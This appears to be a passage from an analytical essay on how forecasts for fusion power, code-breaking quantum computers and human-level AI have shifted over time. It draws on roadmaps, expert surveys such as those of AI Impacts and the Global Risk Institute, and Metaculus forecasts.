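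A lack of money can explain only part of fusion's history of missed forecasts. Bhabha's forecast and the newspapers' came two decades before the 1976 plan. Post's 1971 forecast was conditional on growing budgets, but budgets then grew. ITER is a better test because its members paid for a very large machine, and the expected date of its first plasma still slipped by about a year per year. Becoulet did not include a shortage of money among his reasons for the delay. The US government also paid for the National Ignition Facility, which reached ignition ten years after its target of 2012. These cases make it hard to believe that money was the whole problem, though they don't show that fusion would have slipped just as much with the 1976 plan's budgets.

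Private fusion companies have reported $14.24 billion of funding since the surveys began in 2021, according to the Nuclear Industry Association. In 2025 they still named money as a major obstacle, according to World Nuclear News (*Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*). A company that wants to cite a lack of funding as the reason for a delay in 2035 should publish today how much it needs and when.

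### Quantum roadmaps

Quantum companies have a better record of meeting target dates than fusion projects, at least for the number of qubits on a chip. IBM's roadmaps are the most detailed.

| IBM's roadmap of | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 127 qubits in 2021 | Met |
| 2020 | 433 qubits in 2022 | Met |
| 2020 | 1,121 qubits in 2023 | Met |
| 2022 | 4,158 qubits in 2025, on linked chips | Dropped |
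| 2023 | 200 logical qubits in 2029 | Not yet due |
| 2023 | 2,000 logical qubits in 2033 | Not yet due |

IBM met three targets in a row, with horizons of one to three years. In 2023 it rewrote the roadmap around smaller chips that make fewer errors. It moved the name Kookaburra from the planned 4,158-qubit machine to a much smaller error-correction module, due in 2026. The new roadmap was probably good engineering, since more qubits are little use if they fail too often. But the targets IBM met were for the number of qubits, which it no longer treats as the main goal.

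Other companies' qubit forecasts have been less reliable. In 2018 Rigetti, a smaller American firm, said it would have a 128-qubit machine within a year, but its largest machine in early 2022 had 80 qubits. Quantinuum, however, released its Helios machine in 2025, as its 2024 roadmap had planned.

The target dates for useful machines are much later. In 2021 Google said it would build a useful, error-corrected quantum computer by 2029. It expected the machine to need about a million physical qubits; its Willow chip has 105. Google had passed the first of the six steps on its roadmap in 2019, when it ran a calculation beyond the reach of ordinary computers. It passed the second in 2023 by showing that a larger group of qubits can make fewer errors than a smaller one. It gave no public dates for the later steps, so outsiders can't tell whether it is on schedule.

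Since 2023, IBM has kept 2029 as the date for its first fault-tolerant machine, a date slope of 0, and Quantinuum gives the same year. Some fusion dates also held steady until they were close, although fusion's overall record looks very different. ITER's date for first plasma had a slope of 0 for eight years, until the plan for 2025 collapsed shortly before it was due, and Helion still expected Polaris in 2024 when that date was about a year away. A company has little reason to give up a date that is several years off. The comparison with fusion will be more informative in 2028, when a delay would be hard to hide.

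### Disputes over the dates

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, told financial analysts that 15 years would be an early estimate for very useful quantum computers, 30 would be a late one, and 20 was a figure many people would believe. Twenty years would mean around 2045, sixteen years after the companies' own forecast date. Shares in several quantum firms fell by more than a third the next day. The head of D-Wave, which sells a more specialised kind of quantum machine, replied that Huang was "dead wrong" because customers were already using its products.

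The two men were partly talking about different milestones, one a specialised machine with paying customers and the other a large error-corrected computer. In March Huang invited quantum executives on stage to explain why he had been wrong, and in June he said the field was reaching an inflection point. He gave no new date, so his forecast moved earlier by an unknown amount. Huang had no quantum computer of his own to promote, although Nvidia sells hardware to the people building them. His January answer shows at least that the roadmaps do not represent the views of everyone who follows the field.

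By 2026 some of the public argument, including Aaronson's warning about 2029, was about whether the danger to encryption was coming sooner.

### Deadlines for replacing encryption

Governments have to act on these dates whether or not they believe them. In 2022 the White House told US agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. In November 2024 a draft plan from NIST, the US standards agency, kept 2035 as the year after which government systems may no longer use RSA, and added that agencies should be moving away from RSA-2048 after 2030. In March 2025 Britain's cyber-security agency set target dates of 2028 for finding every vulnerable system, 2031 for replacing the most important ones and 2035 for replacing the rest. Australia chose a single, stricter date, the end of 2030.

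The final US deadline therefore had a date slope of 0 between 2022 and 2024, while the first serious restriction moved earlier. Both dates depend on how long the replacement takes and how long secrets have to last, as well as on when a code-breaking machine arrives, so neither is a government forecast of its arrival. An attacker can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. A medical record sent under RSA in 2034 that should stay private for 20 years is safe only if nobody builds a code-breaking machine before 2054. An official who thinks the machine is most likely to arrive in 2045 could still reasonably want RSA gone by 2030.

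## Expert surveys on quantum computers that break encryption

Officials who set a deadline for replacing RSA need some idea of when a quantum computer will be able to break it. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed experts on this every year since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, which studies risk in financial services. Both work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. Mosca co-founded the company and runs it.

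The main survey question is still how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number within a day (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*). The experts answer separately for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, each time choosing one of seven probability bands. The bands are narrow at the extremes and wide in the middle because a risk manager cares more about a move from under 1% to over 1% than about one from 30% to 35%.

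These are the answers of the 32 experts who took part in 2024. The second column will be explained below.

| Answer | Lowest and highest value | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (< 1%) | 0–1% | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very unlikely (< 5%) | 1–5% | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikely (< 30%) | 5–30% | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither (about 50%) | 30–70% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
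| Likely (> 70%) | 70–95% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Very likely (> 95%) | 95–99% | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Extremely likely (> 99%) | 99–100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Average** | | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% | 60–82% | 77–92% |

Almost none of the experts expect a quantum computer that can break encryption within five years, and most expect one within thirty. They disagree most about the chances within 10 and 15 years, where their probability estimates range from under 1% to over 95%.

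### From bands to a forecast date

Respondents choose probability bands rather than naming a year, so the forecast date has to be calculated from the bands. Mosca and Piani convert each answer into two numbers, using the lowest value in the band for a "pessimistic" reading and the highest for an "optimistic" one. "Optimistic" here means that the machine comes sooner, which is bad for anyone who relies on RSA. The bottom row of the table shows the averages over the panel. The median forecast date is the point at which the average reaches 50%, and linear interpolation between neighbouring columns is good enough to find it.

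In 2024 the optimistic average was 34.4% at 10 years and 62.3% at 15, so the horizon is

10 + 5 × (50 − 34.4) / (62.3 − 34.4) = 12.8 years

The pessimistic average doesn't reach 50% until after the 15-year column:

15 + 5 × (50 − 38.7) / (60.4 − 38.7) = 17.6 years

The same 32 people therefore expected the machine in late 2036 or in mid-2041, depending on how one interprets their answers. An interpretation halfway between the two gives 14.9 years, or late 2038. Mosca and Piani warn against treating this figure as a best estimate, but it is useful for comparing one survey with the next.

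### The date since 2022

The next table applies this to the later editions. Its probabilities come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report* for 2022, 2023 (Mosca and Piani, 2024), 2024 and 2025 (Mosca and Piani). The 15-year optimistic figures for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from the published counts.

| Edition | Experts | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Date, optimistic | Date, halfway | Date, pessimistic |
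|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31–55% | 2036.1 | 2038.3 | 2040.4 |
| 2023 | 37 | 31% (optimistic) | 33% (pessimistic) | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 39–62% | 2036.8 | 2038.9 | 2041.6 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% | 2035.2 | 2037.6 | 2039.8 |
| **Date slope** | | | | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

All three slopes are close to 0, so on these figures the forecast date has barely changed and the wait has shrunk by slightly more than a year per year. The choice of reading moves the date by four or five years but barely affects the slope. The 2025 edition came out in March 2026, but counting every edition from its publication date gives similar slopes, between −0.15 and −0.06.

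The three-year average combines two different movements. Between 2022 and 2024 the halfway date moved later, with a slope of 0.3. This is close to the slope of about 0.2 that an unbiased panel should show when it hears no news. That figure is the hazard rate for the next five years divided by the hazard rate around the forecast date, which the panel's 2024 answers implied were about 2% and 9% a year, respectively.

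Mosca and Piani made a similar check by comparing different editions' forecasts for the same calendar year. The 2022 panel gave a 10–27% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2032, and interpolating the 2024 answers gives 13–26% for the same year. The editions agree even more closely when only the 14 people who had answered every survey since 2019 are counted. Mosca and Piani infer that the experts see steady progress.

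In the 2025 edition, the halfway date moved 1.3 years earlier. According to the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the experts pointed to error correction on Google's Willow chip, progress with neutral atoms, and new, lower estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048. Several even lower estimates appeared in the weeks after the survey closed, so the panel's next answers may well change again.

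### The first three editions

A trend line that starts in 2022 may make the field's progress look faster than it was. Ivezic reports that the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the ones that followed. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip of 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital was tighter and some research had paused. The Global Risk Institute's 2022 edition gave a slightly different explanation, that the 2021 answers might have been "extra optimistic", in line with what the same experts had said about funding. The forecast date moved later around 2022 and has since moved earlier again.

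The size of the shift depends on the results of the first survey, and the best-known summary of them is ambiguous. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) reports that 22.7% of the 2019 experts thought a code-breaking machine "likely or highly likely" by 2030, and 50% by 2035 (consistent with 5 and 11 people out of 22). The survey used "likely" to mean a probability above 70%, but Sevilla and Riedel may also have counted people who answered "about 50%". For each interpretation, the table shows the year by which half of each panel gave at least the stated probability.

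| Meaning of "likely" | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Date slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2034 | 2040.5 | 2042.1 | 2038.9 | 1.0 |
| About 50% or more | 2034 | 2036.2 | 2036.7 | 2035.0 | 0.3 |

The looser interpretation of the summary is more plausible than the literal one, which makes quantum computing look exactly like the fusion joke. If "likely" meant above 70%, the share of experts giving that answer for the next ten years would have fallen from 23% in 2019 to 5% in 2022, but the 2022 report's comparison of all four surveys showed that the estimates generally tended to grow. A slope of 0.3 is therefore the better guess for the whole series. It drops to 0.1 if the first date is 2035, the year Sevilla and Riedel use, instead of 2034 (15 years after 2019).

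Readers who want one number often skip the interpolation and take the first column in which most experts say "about 50%" or more. *Predicting 2037*, an article on Ivezic's website, picked the 15-year mark in the 2022 edition as the tipping point. Inside Quantum Technology had already taken "fifteen years" from the 2021 edition, which means 2036. The tipping point was still at 15 years in 2024. This shortcut gives a constant horizon, with a slope of exactly 1, because the columns are five years apart and the horizon has to fall by several years before the answer changes. In 2025 the answer fell to 10 years, where exactly half of the experts gave a chance of about 50% or more.

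### How much of the movement is noise

Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* drew on nearly fifty experts. The panel has since shrunk to 26, so one person's answer can noticeably change the average. An expert whose estimate rises from 29% one year to 31% the next moves up a band, which adds 40 points to their own optimistic figure and 1.5 points to the average.

Three such moves would account for less than 5 of the 15 points by which the optimistic 10-year average rose between 2024 and 2025, so Ivezic overstates the problem in arguing that two or three could produce a headline. If the two panels were separate random samples, chance would produce a change as large as this one, on the halfway reading, about one time in six. Many of the same people answered both times, which makes chance a less likely explanation than this would imply, but the rise is still only one observation.

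The effect of experts leaving the panel is harder to judge. Mosca and Piani try to keep the original group and invite others from a list of more than a hundred leading researchers, some of whom decline or don't reply. If people who had lost interest in quantum computing were more likely to drop out, the forecast date would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind. The 2025 panel included nobody based in China, although its members considered China the country most likely to challenge North America's lead.

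The experts also have a stake in the answer. Most of them work on quantum computers, and Mosca and Piani note that more of the academics now have roles in companies too. The two also disclose at the front of the report that their firm sells protection against quantum attacks. If the experts' commercial stake keeps growing, their predicted date could get earlier over the years.

Even so, the respondents know the hardware, and several are openly doubtful. In 2022 one anonymous respondent never put the probability above 50%, reasoning that in 20 years somebody would either have built the machine or have found out what prevents it. In 2024 a respondent gave the same reason in nearly the same words, but now allowed "approximately 20–25 years". If this was the same person, the date by which they expected the question to be settled had moved from 2042 to between 2044 and 2049. That is a slope of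 at least 1, meaning the date moved back by at least a year for each year that passed.

### Extrapolating the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel tried to forecast when quantum computers will be able to break encryption by using hardware data instead of expert opinion. They collected published data on quantum computers and based their main forecast on 39 reports from 2007 to 2020 about machines with superconducting qubits. They fitted one exponential trend to the record qubit counts and another to the record-low error rates, then extended both. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the reports at random 1,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

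The two trends have to be combined, because a million bad qubits are useless. Sevilla and Riedel therefore estimate how many error-corrected qubits a machine could support. If it has N physical qubits, each two-qubit operation fails with probability p, and the corrected qubits may fail with probability 10⁻¹⁸, their formula for the number of "generalized logical qubits" is

N / [4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]²

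At an error rate of 0.1%, the expression in brackets is 63, so one logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. The measure can be a fraction, unlike a real count of logical qubits, so Sevilla and Riedel can use it to track machines that are still too small to have a logical qubit. They set the threshold for fault tolerance at 1 and for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100.

| Milestone | 5% date | Median | 95% date |
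|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation gave a median of about 30 years until a quantum computer could break RSA-2048. They call their results "more pessimistic but broadly comparable" to the 2019 survey, but this overstates the agreement. Half of the survey's panel named 2035, while the extrapolation gave less than a 5% chance of this happening before 2039.

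They also considered their assumptions optimistic. They used only the best machines, ignored the trade-off between the number and quality of qubits, and assumed that exponential progress would continue. They meant the forecast as a soft upper limit on the speed of progress and did not adopt its probabilities as their own. The forecast is also sensitive to seemingly minor choices, since starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 makes the dates much earlier, and fitting all machines instead of only the record-holders makes them much later.

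The near-term half of the forecast can already be roughly checked. Sevilla and Riedel describe its milestone as proof-of-concept quantum error correction. Google's Willow chip demonstrated something like that before 2026. According to Ivezic, its logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. By Sevilla and Riedel's description, progress was faster than the supposed upper limit. But Willow only stored information. The calculation by IBM and the University of Chicago with 70 logical qubits came in 2026, within the forecast range and about four years ahead of the median.

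Under the formula, the milestone is still some way off. Willow's 105 qubits would amount to 0.03 of a generalized logical qubit even at an error rate of 0.1%. The formula requires an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which suits an enormous computation but is far stricter than a first demonstration needs. The forecast therefore looks somewhat too late by ordinary standards, though it has not failed under the formula's definition. This is little evidence about the 2050 date for RSA-2048, but the number of logical qubits needed has fallen well below 4,100 since the forecast, which would bring that date forward too.

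### Other surveys and the years before 2019

People who run computer systems expect a code-breaking quantum computer much sooner than the people trying to build one. In a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 IT and security staff, reported by Quantum Zeitgeist in *Entrust's 2026 Report*, 54% of the American security practitioners expected one within five years. In DigiCert's *Quantum Readiness Outlook*, about half of respondents expected current encryption to be broken within five years, and 85% within ten. Of the 32 experts Mosca and Piani surveyed in 2024, only 3 put the chance within five years at "about 50%" or higher. Entrust and DigiCert both sell security products, and their respondents had probably heard more warnings than results from physics laboratories.

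A German government study is closer to the expert panel. A participant in the discussion following Bashiri (2025), *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, quotes the study's conservative estimate that code-breaking quantum computers will probably exist within 16 years, or by about 2041. This is close to the pessimistic date from the 2024 survey.

Few forecasts from before 2019 can be compared with these surveys or used to test the common claim that quantum computers have always been ten years away. Nobody seems to have asked a panel the same question year after year, and an early US government roadmap dealt with smaller steps. The National Academies' *New Cryptography Must Be Developed and Deployed Now* (2018) put a code-breaking machine "at least a decade away", which sets a lower limit of 2028 but gives no forecast date. In 2025, Mosca and Piani's experts gave a 49% chance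 of such a machine within ten years, on the optimistic reading. Quoting both as "ten years away" would suggest a constant horizon, but ten years was the minimum wait in the 2018 statement and close to the optimistic median in 2025.

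## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which found the mistake about experts in the old AI predictions, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to thousands of people who have published at leading AI conferences, whereas Mosca and Piani question a few dozen experts on quantum hardware. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the latest AI Impacts results, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

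The main question is when HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will be feasible. According to the instructions quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*, respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, think about "feasibility, not adoption", and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Mowshowitz calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical from round to round, so new wording can't explain much of the change in forecasts.

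Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives all four forecast dates.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI date | Horizon | Date slope since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | – |
| August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | −0.3 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | −10 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 17 years | −4.3 |

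(Horizons count from the survey year, with December 2024 treated as 2025. The last two slopes each cover 14 months.)

Some sources, including the paper on the 2023 survey by Korzekwa and colleagues, give the 2022 survey's date as 2060, which makes the jump in 2023 thirteen years instead of twelve. The fusion and quantum records show no comparable jump. When Mosca and Piani's panel became more optimistic in 2025, its date moved by 1.3 years.

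### The turn came after 2022

The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between the first survey and the last. Seventeen of those years came in the 28 months after August 2022, a date slope of −7.3. A least-squares line through all four surveys has a slope of about −2, which is too steep for the early surveys and too shallow for the later ones. Extended to the diagonal, where the forecast date equals the survey date, that line puts HLMI in 2032, while a line through only the last two surveys puts it in early 2028. The example of the James Webb telescope is a good reason not to trust either extrapolation.

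In August 2022 the researchers' forecast date was still within two years of their 2016 date, which fits poorly with the common claim that AGI forecasts began to shorten around 2020. AI Impacts ran no survey in between, so the date could have moved later until 2020 and then moved back, but the series shows no sign of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys. Its release is the obvious explanation for the jump between them, although the timing alone can't prove it.

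The change looks larger once it is compared with what an unbiased forecast would have done without news. Korzekwa and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 as well as a 50% chance by 2047. The first figure implies a hazard rate of about 3% a year up to 2027. Getting from 10% to 50% over the next 20 years also takes about 3% a year:

ln(0.9 / 0.5) / 20 ≈ 0.029

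So the researchers' combined forecast has nearly the constant hazard rate that would justify the fusion joke. Without news, their date should have slipped by about a year per year, from 2047 to 2048 by the next survey. It came forward to 2042 instead, so the researchers had absorbed about six years' worth of good news in 14 months. (This is approximate, since each researcher updates a separate forecast and not the combined one.)

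If the 2016 forecast had a similar shape, six uneventful years should have pushed the date several years later. Since the date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, researchers would already have been growing more optimistic before ChatGPT, though much more slowly than afterwards. However, their answers about full automation suggest the opposite.

### Full automation of labour

AI Impacts asks some respondents about full automation of labour, which concerns occupations rather than tasks. The 2016 date below comes from the text of a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, and the last date comes from Portfolio.

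| Survey | Full automation date | Horizon | Date slope since the previous survey | Years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2138 | 122 years | – | 77 |
| August 2022 | 2164 | 142 years | 4.3 | 105 |
| October 2023 | 2116 | 93 years | −41 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2098 | 73 years | −15 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation became 26 years later. Without any news about AI, it would have become about six years later. Answers to this question therefore suggest that researchers heard bad news, although answers to the other question suggest good news over the same period. The simplest conclusion is that their views had no clear direction before 2022.

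After 2022, the expected wait roughly halved for both questions, from 37 years to 17 for HLMI and from 142 to 73 for full automation, so the two agree much better than the dates suggest. If the shape of the forecasts stayed about the same, researchers roughly doubled the yearly chance they gave to either milestone. The slope is −41 for full automation and only −10 for HLMI because the same proportional change moves a more distant date by more years.

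The forecast dates are much less believable than the changes in them between surveys. If occupations are just bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours argued, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the surveyed researchers put it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, though the definitions and how the questions are asked may both contribute. The preceding questions probably matter. Before respondents give a date for full automation, they consider several particular occupations and name one that they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well choose a later year than someone who has thought about tasks in general.

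Whatever the reason, the two dates are inconsistent, so at least one of them can't be what the researchers would say after thinking it through. People who quote 2042 as "when AI researchers expect AGI" are using only the earlier date.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Some respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others estimate the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. The answers should agree, but the second group tends to put HLMI later.

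A small inconsistency in a researcher's answers can shift the forecast date by many years. Suppose a researcher asked for the 50% year says "in 20 years", but would have said 30% if asked for the chance within 20 years. With a constant hazard rate, a 30% chance within 20 years means a 50% chance within 39 years. The two questions therefore give forecast dates almost two decades apart for the same person, which is more than the surveys' forecast date has moved since 2022.

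AI Impacts has used both forms of the question throughout and combines the answers, so the difference between the forms affects the level of the date much more than its slope. If anything, the form of the question biases the results against finding a shrinking horizon. A respondent who vaguely remembers that HLMI has "about a 30% chance in 20 years", and repeats this in every survey, has a date slope of 1, meaning that the forecast date moves one year later each year. Such answers would produce a constant horizon, as in fusion, but the survey shows a shrinking one.

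*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn the survey answers into a single date. They fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, and the headline date depends on the choices made. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averages the results, so its HLMI date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. This is different from the median of the respondents' own 50% years.

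Suppose three researchers each assume a constant hazard rate for AGI and give it a 50% chance of arriving within 20, 30 and 1,000 years respectively. The median is 30 years, but the average of their three probability curves doesn't reach 50% for 47 years, because the third researcher's curve rises so slowly. If that researcher shortens their estimate to 100 years and the others keep theirs, the average reaches 50% after 36 years, 11 years sooner, while the median stays at 30.

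The survey's movement since 2022 could therefore mean that typical researchers expect HLMI much sooner, or that the most sceptical ones have become less sceptical. Either would be a real change of opinion, but the headline date doesn't show which occurred.

### Whether the same kind of people answered

The largest jump coincided with a change in the sample. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 survey it invited authors from six conferences and journals, and the number of respondents almost quadrupled, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). New respondents who forecast earlier dates could have caused the jump.

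If authors from the original two conferences still said 2059, and everyone's forecast has the constant-hazard shape, newcomers making up half of the 2023 sample would have to give a date of about 2040 to bring the combined date down to 2047. If they made up three quarters, 2044 would be enough. A gap of 15 to 20 years seems too big for people who do similar work and often publish at several of the same conferences, although a smaller gap could account for part of the jump. The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the previous one, and the date still came forward by five years.

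Chance is also a poor explanation for a five-year shift. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of respondents. With 100 widely spread answers, chance could easily produce a shift of five years, but with the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the equivalent shift is just over one year. The 2024 sample was smaller, but still large enough to make a five-year shift by chance unlikely.

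Non-response may have biased the results. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary by Grace, the head of AI Impacts, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently. Korzekwa and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could identify, but it doesn't show whether people who didn't reply held different opinions.

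A falling response rate could also make the forecast appear to move earlier, if the people who lost interest were the ones who expected late dates. Suppose nobody changed their mind between 2023 and 2024, but a third of the people willing to answer in 2023 were no longer willing a year later. To produce the observed shift, that third would have had to forecast a date of about 2064, against 2042 for everyone else. A 22-year difference between the two groups is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence.

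AI Impacts' headline dates come from mostly different people in each survey, because each survey draws on a new list of recent authors. Even if AI Impacts had invited all 738 of the 2022 respondents again in 2023, only about 110 would have answered at the ordinary response rate, making up 4% of the 2023 sample. People who answer one survey are more likely to answer another, so the true number could be higher, but it can't exceed 738. For the comparison with 2016, the limit is 352.

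Other biases affect every round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Company researchers tend to expect AGI sooner, so the two biases push in opposite directions. If they have been disappearing from the sample, forecasts may have shortened even more than the surveys show.

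None of these problems seems big enough to account for the whole shift after 2022. But the date could still be wrong, even though 1,580 people agreed on it. AI experts' recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Before 2016

The trend looks very different if an earlier survey is included. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts when HLMI would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. If the first AI Impacts survey asked the same question of the same kind of people, the forecast date moved from about 2045 to 2061 in three or four years, a date slope of about 5. The 2024 forecasts would then have only returned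 to the dates given twelve years earlier.

A slip of 16 years would be remarkable if it were real. The answers of Müller and Bostrom's respondents imply a hazard rate for HLMI of about 2% a year before 2045 and 5% a year afterwards, so without news their forecast date should have slipped by less than half a year per year. A 16-year slip would require a lot of bad news about AI progress, and there was very little. During this period, neural networks took over image recognition and a computer beat one of the world's best Go players.

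The comparison fails because the two surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) very differently. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts defines it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. A forecaster whose opinions had not changed would therefore give an earlier date under the first definition.

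The surveys also sampled different people. Müller and Bostrom polled members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI authors, but most of their answers came from people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published technical papers, few of whom were working on AGI in 2016. In the public predictions that AI Impacts cleaned up, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers, a gap about as large as the apparent slip from 2045 to 2061.

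The series therefore has to start in 2016, which leaves only one interval before the forecast dates began to change. The dates held steady over those six years, but that record is too short to show that AI researchers' forecast dates normally stay the same.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The AI Impacts forecast dates were 21 months old when they were published, and a great deal happened in AI during that time. The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent ones, from its regular surveys of a fixed panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

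The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

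The condition makes these dates earlier than an ordinary median. With a 20% chance that agreement never comes before 2100, a 50% chance overall requires 62.5% on the conditional forecast, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Interpolating between the experts' 2050 and 2065 puts this in about 2057. That is a horizon of 31 years, not 24. (Multiplying two medians from a panel is only a rough way to combine them.)

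This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI but easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. The panel's AGI should therefore arrive before HLMI, yet even its conditional date of 2050 is eight years later than the date the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave for HLMI more than a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from asking when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after somebody builds it. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered. The two figures don't show that experts moved their date from 2042 to 2050 between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026.

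In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI when a system would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median forecast was therefore about three years. This result depends partly on the definition, which excludes physical work and ignores cost, and partly on the sample. A poll of 103 people found online is weak evidence about researchers in general.

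The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier forecast from its panel of when AGI will arrive, so we cannot calculate how fast that forecast has moved. It did ask the panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

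Because these are the same people, a change in the sample can't have caused the rise. Over nine months, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. This shows that some individual forecasters became more impressed by AI, but it can't confirm the jump of 2023, because they were forecasting AI's importance in 2040 rather than when AGI will arrive.

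## Forecasting platforms and revised personal forecasts of AGI

Surveys take place months or years apart, so they can't show exactly when opinions changed. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability curve over possible arrival dates and revise it on any day. Metaculus combines the curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. In August 2025, the combined curve on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. It left 2.3% for dates after 2200.

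Metaculus scores its users for accuracy, which motivates them to keep their forecasts up to date, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. This works less well for AGI than for elections because users don't get final scores until the milestone arrives. Someone who lost interest in 2022 has little reason to return and correct an old forecast.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

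Metaculus first called its easier milestone simply "AGI". The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for one system that can do four things a typical college-educated person finds easy:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, where judges can't tell the program from a person in a typed conversation
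- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to
- beat three quarters of students on the maths part of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified" rather than a bundle of separate programs, so that it can explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees in the game.

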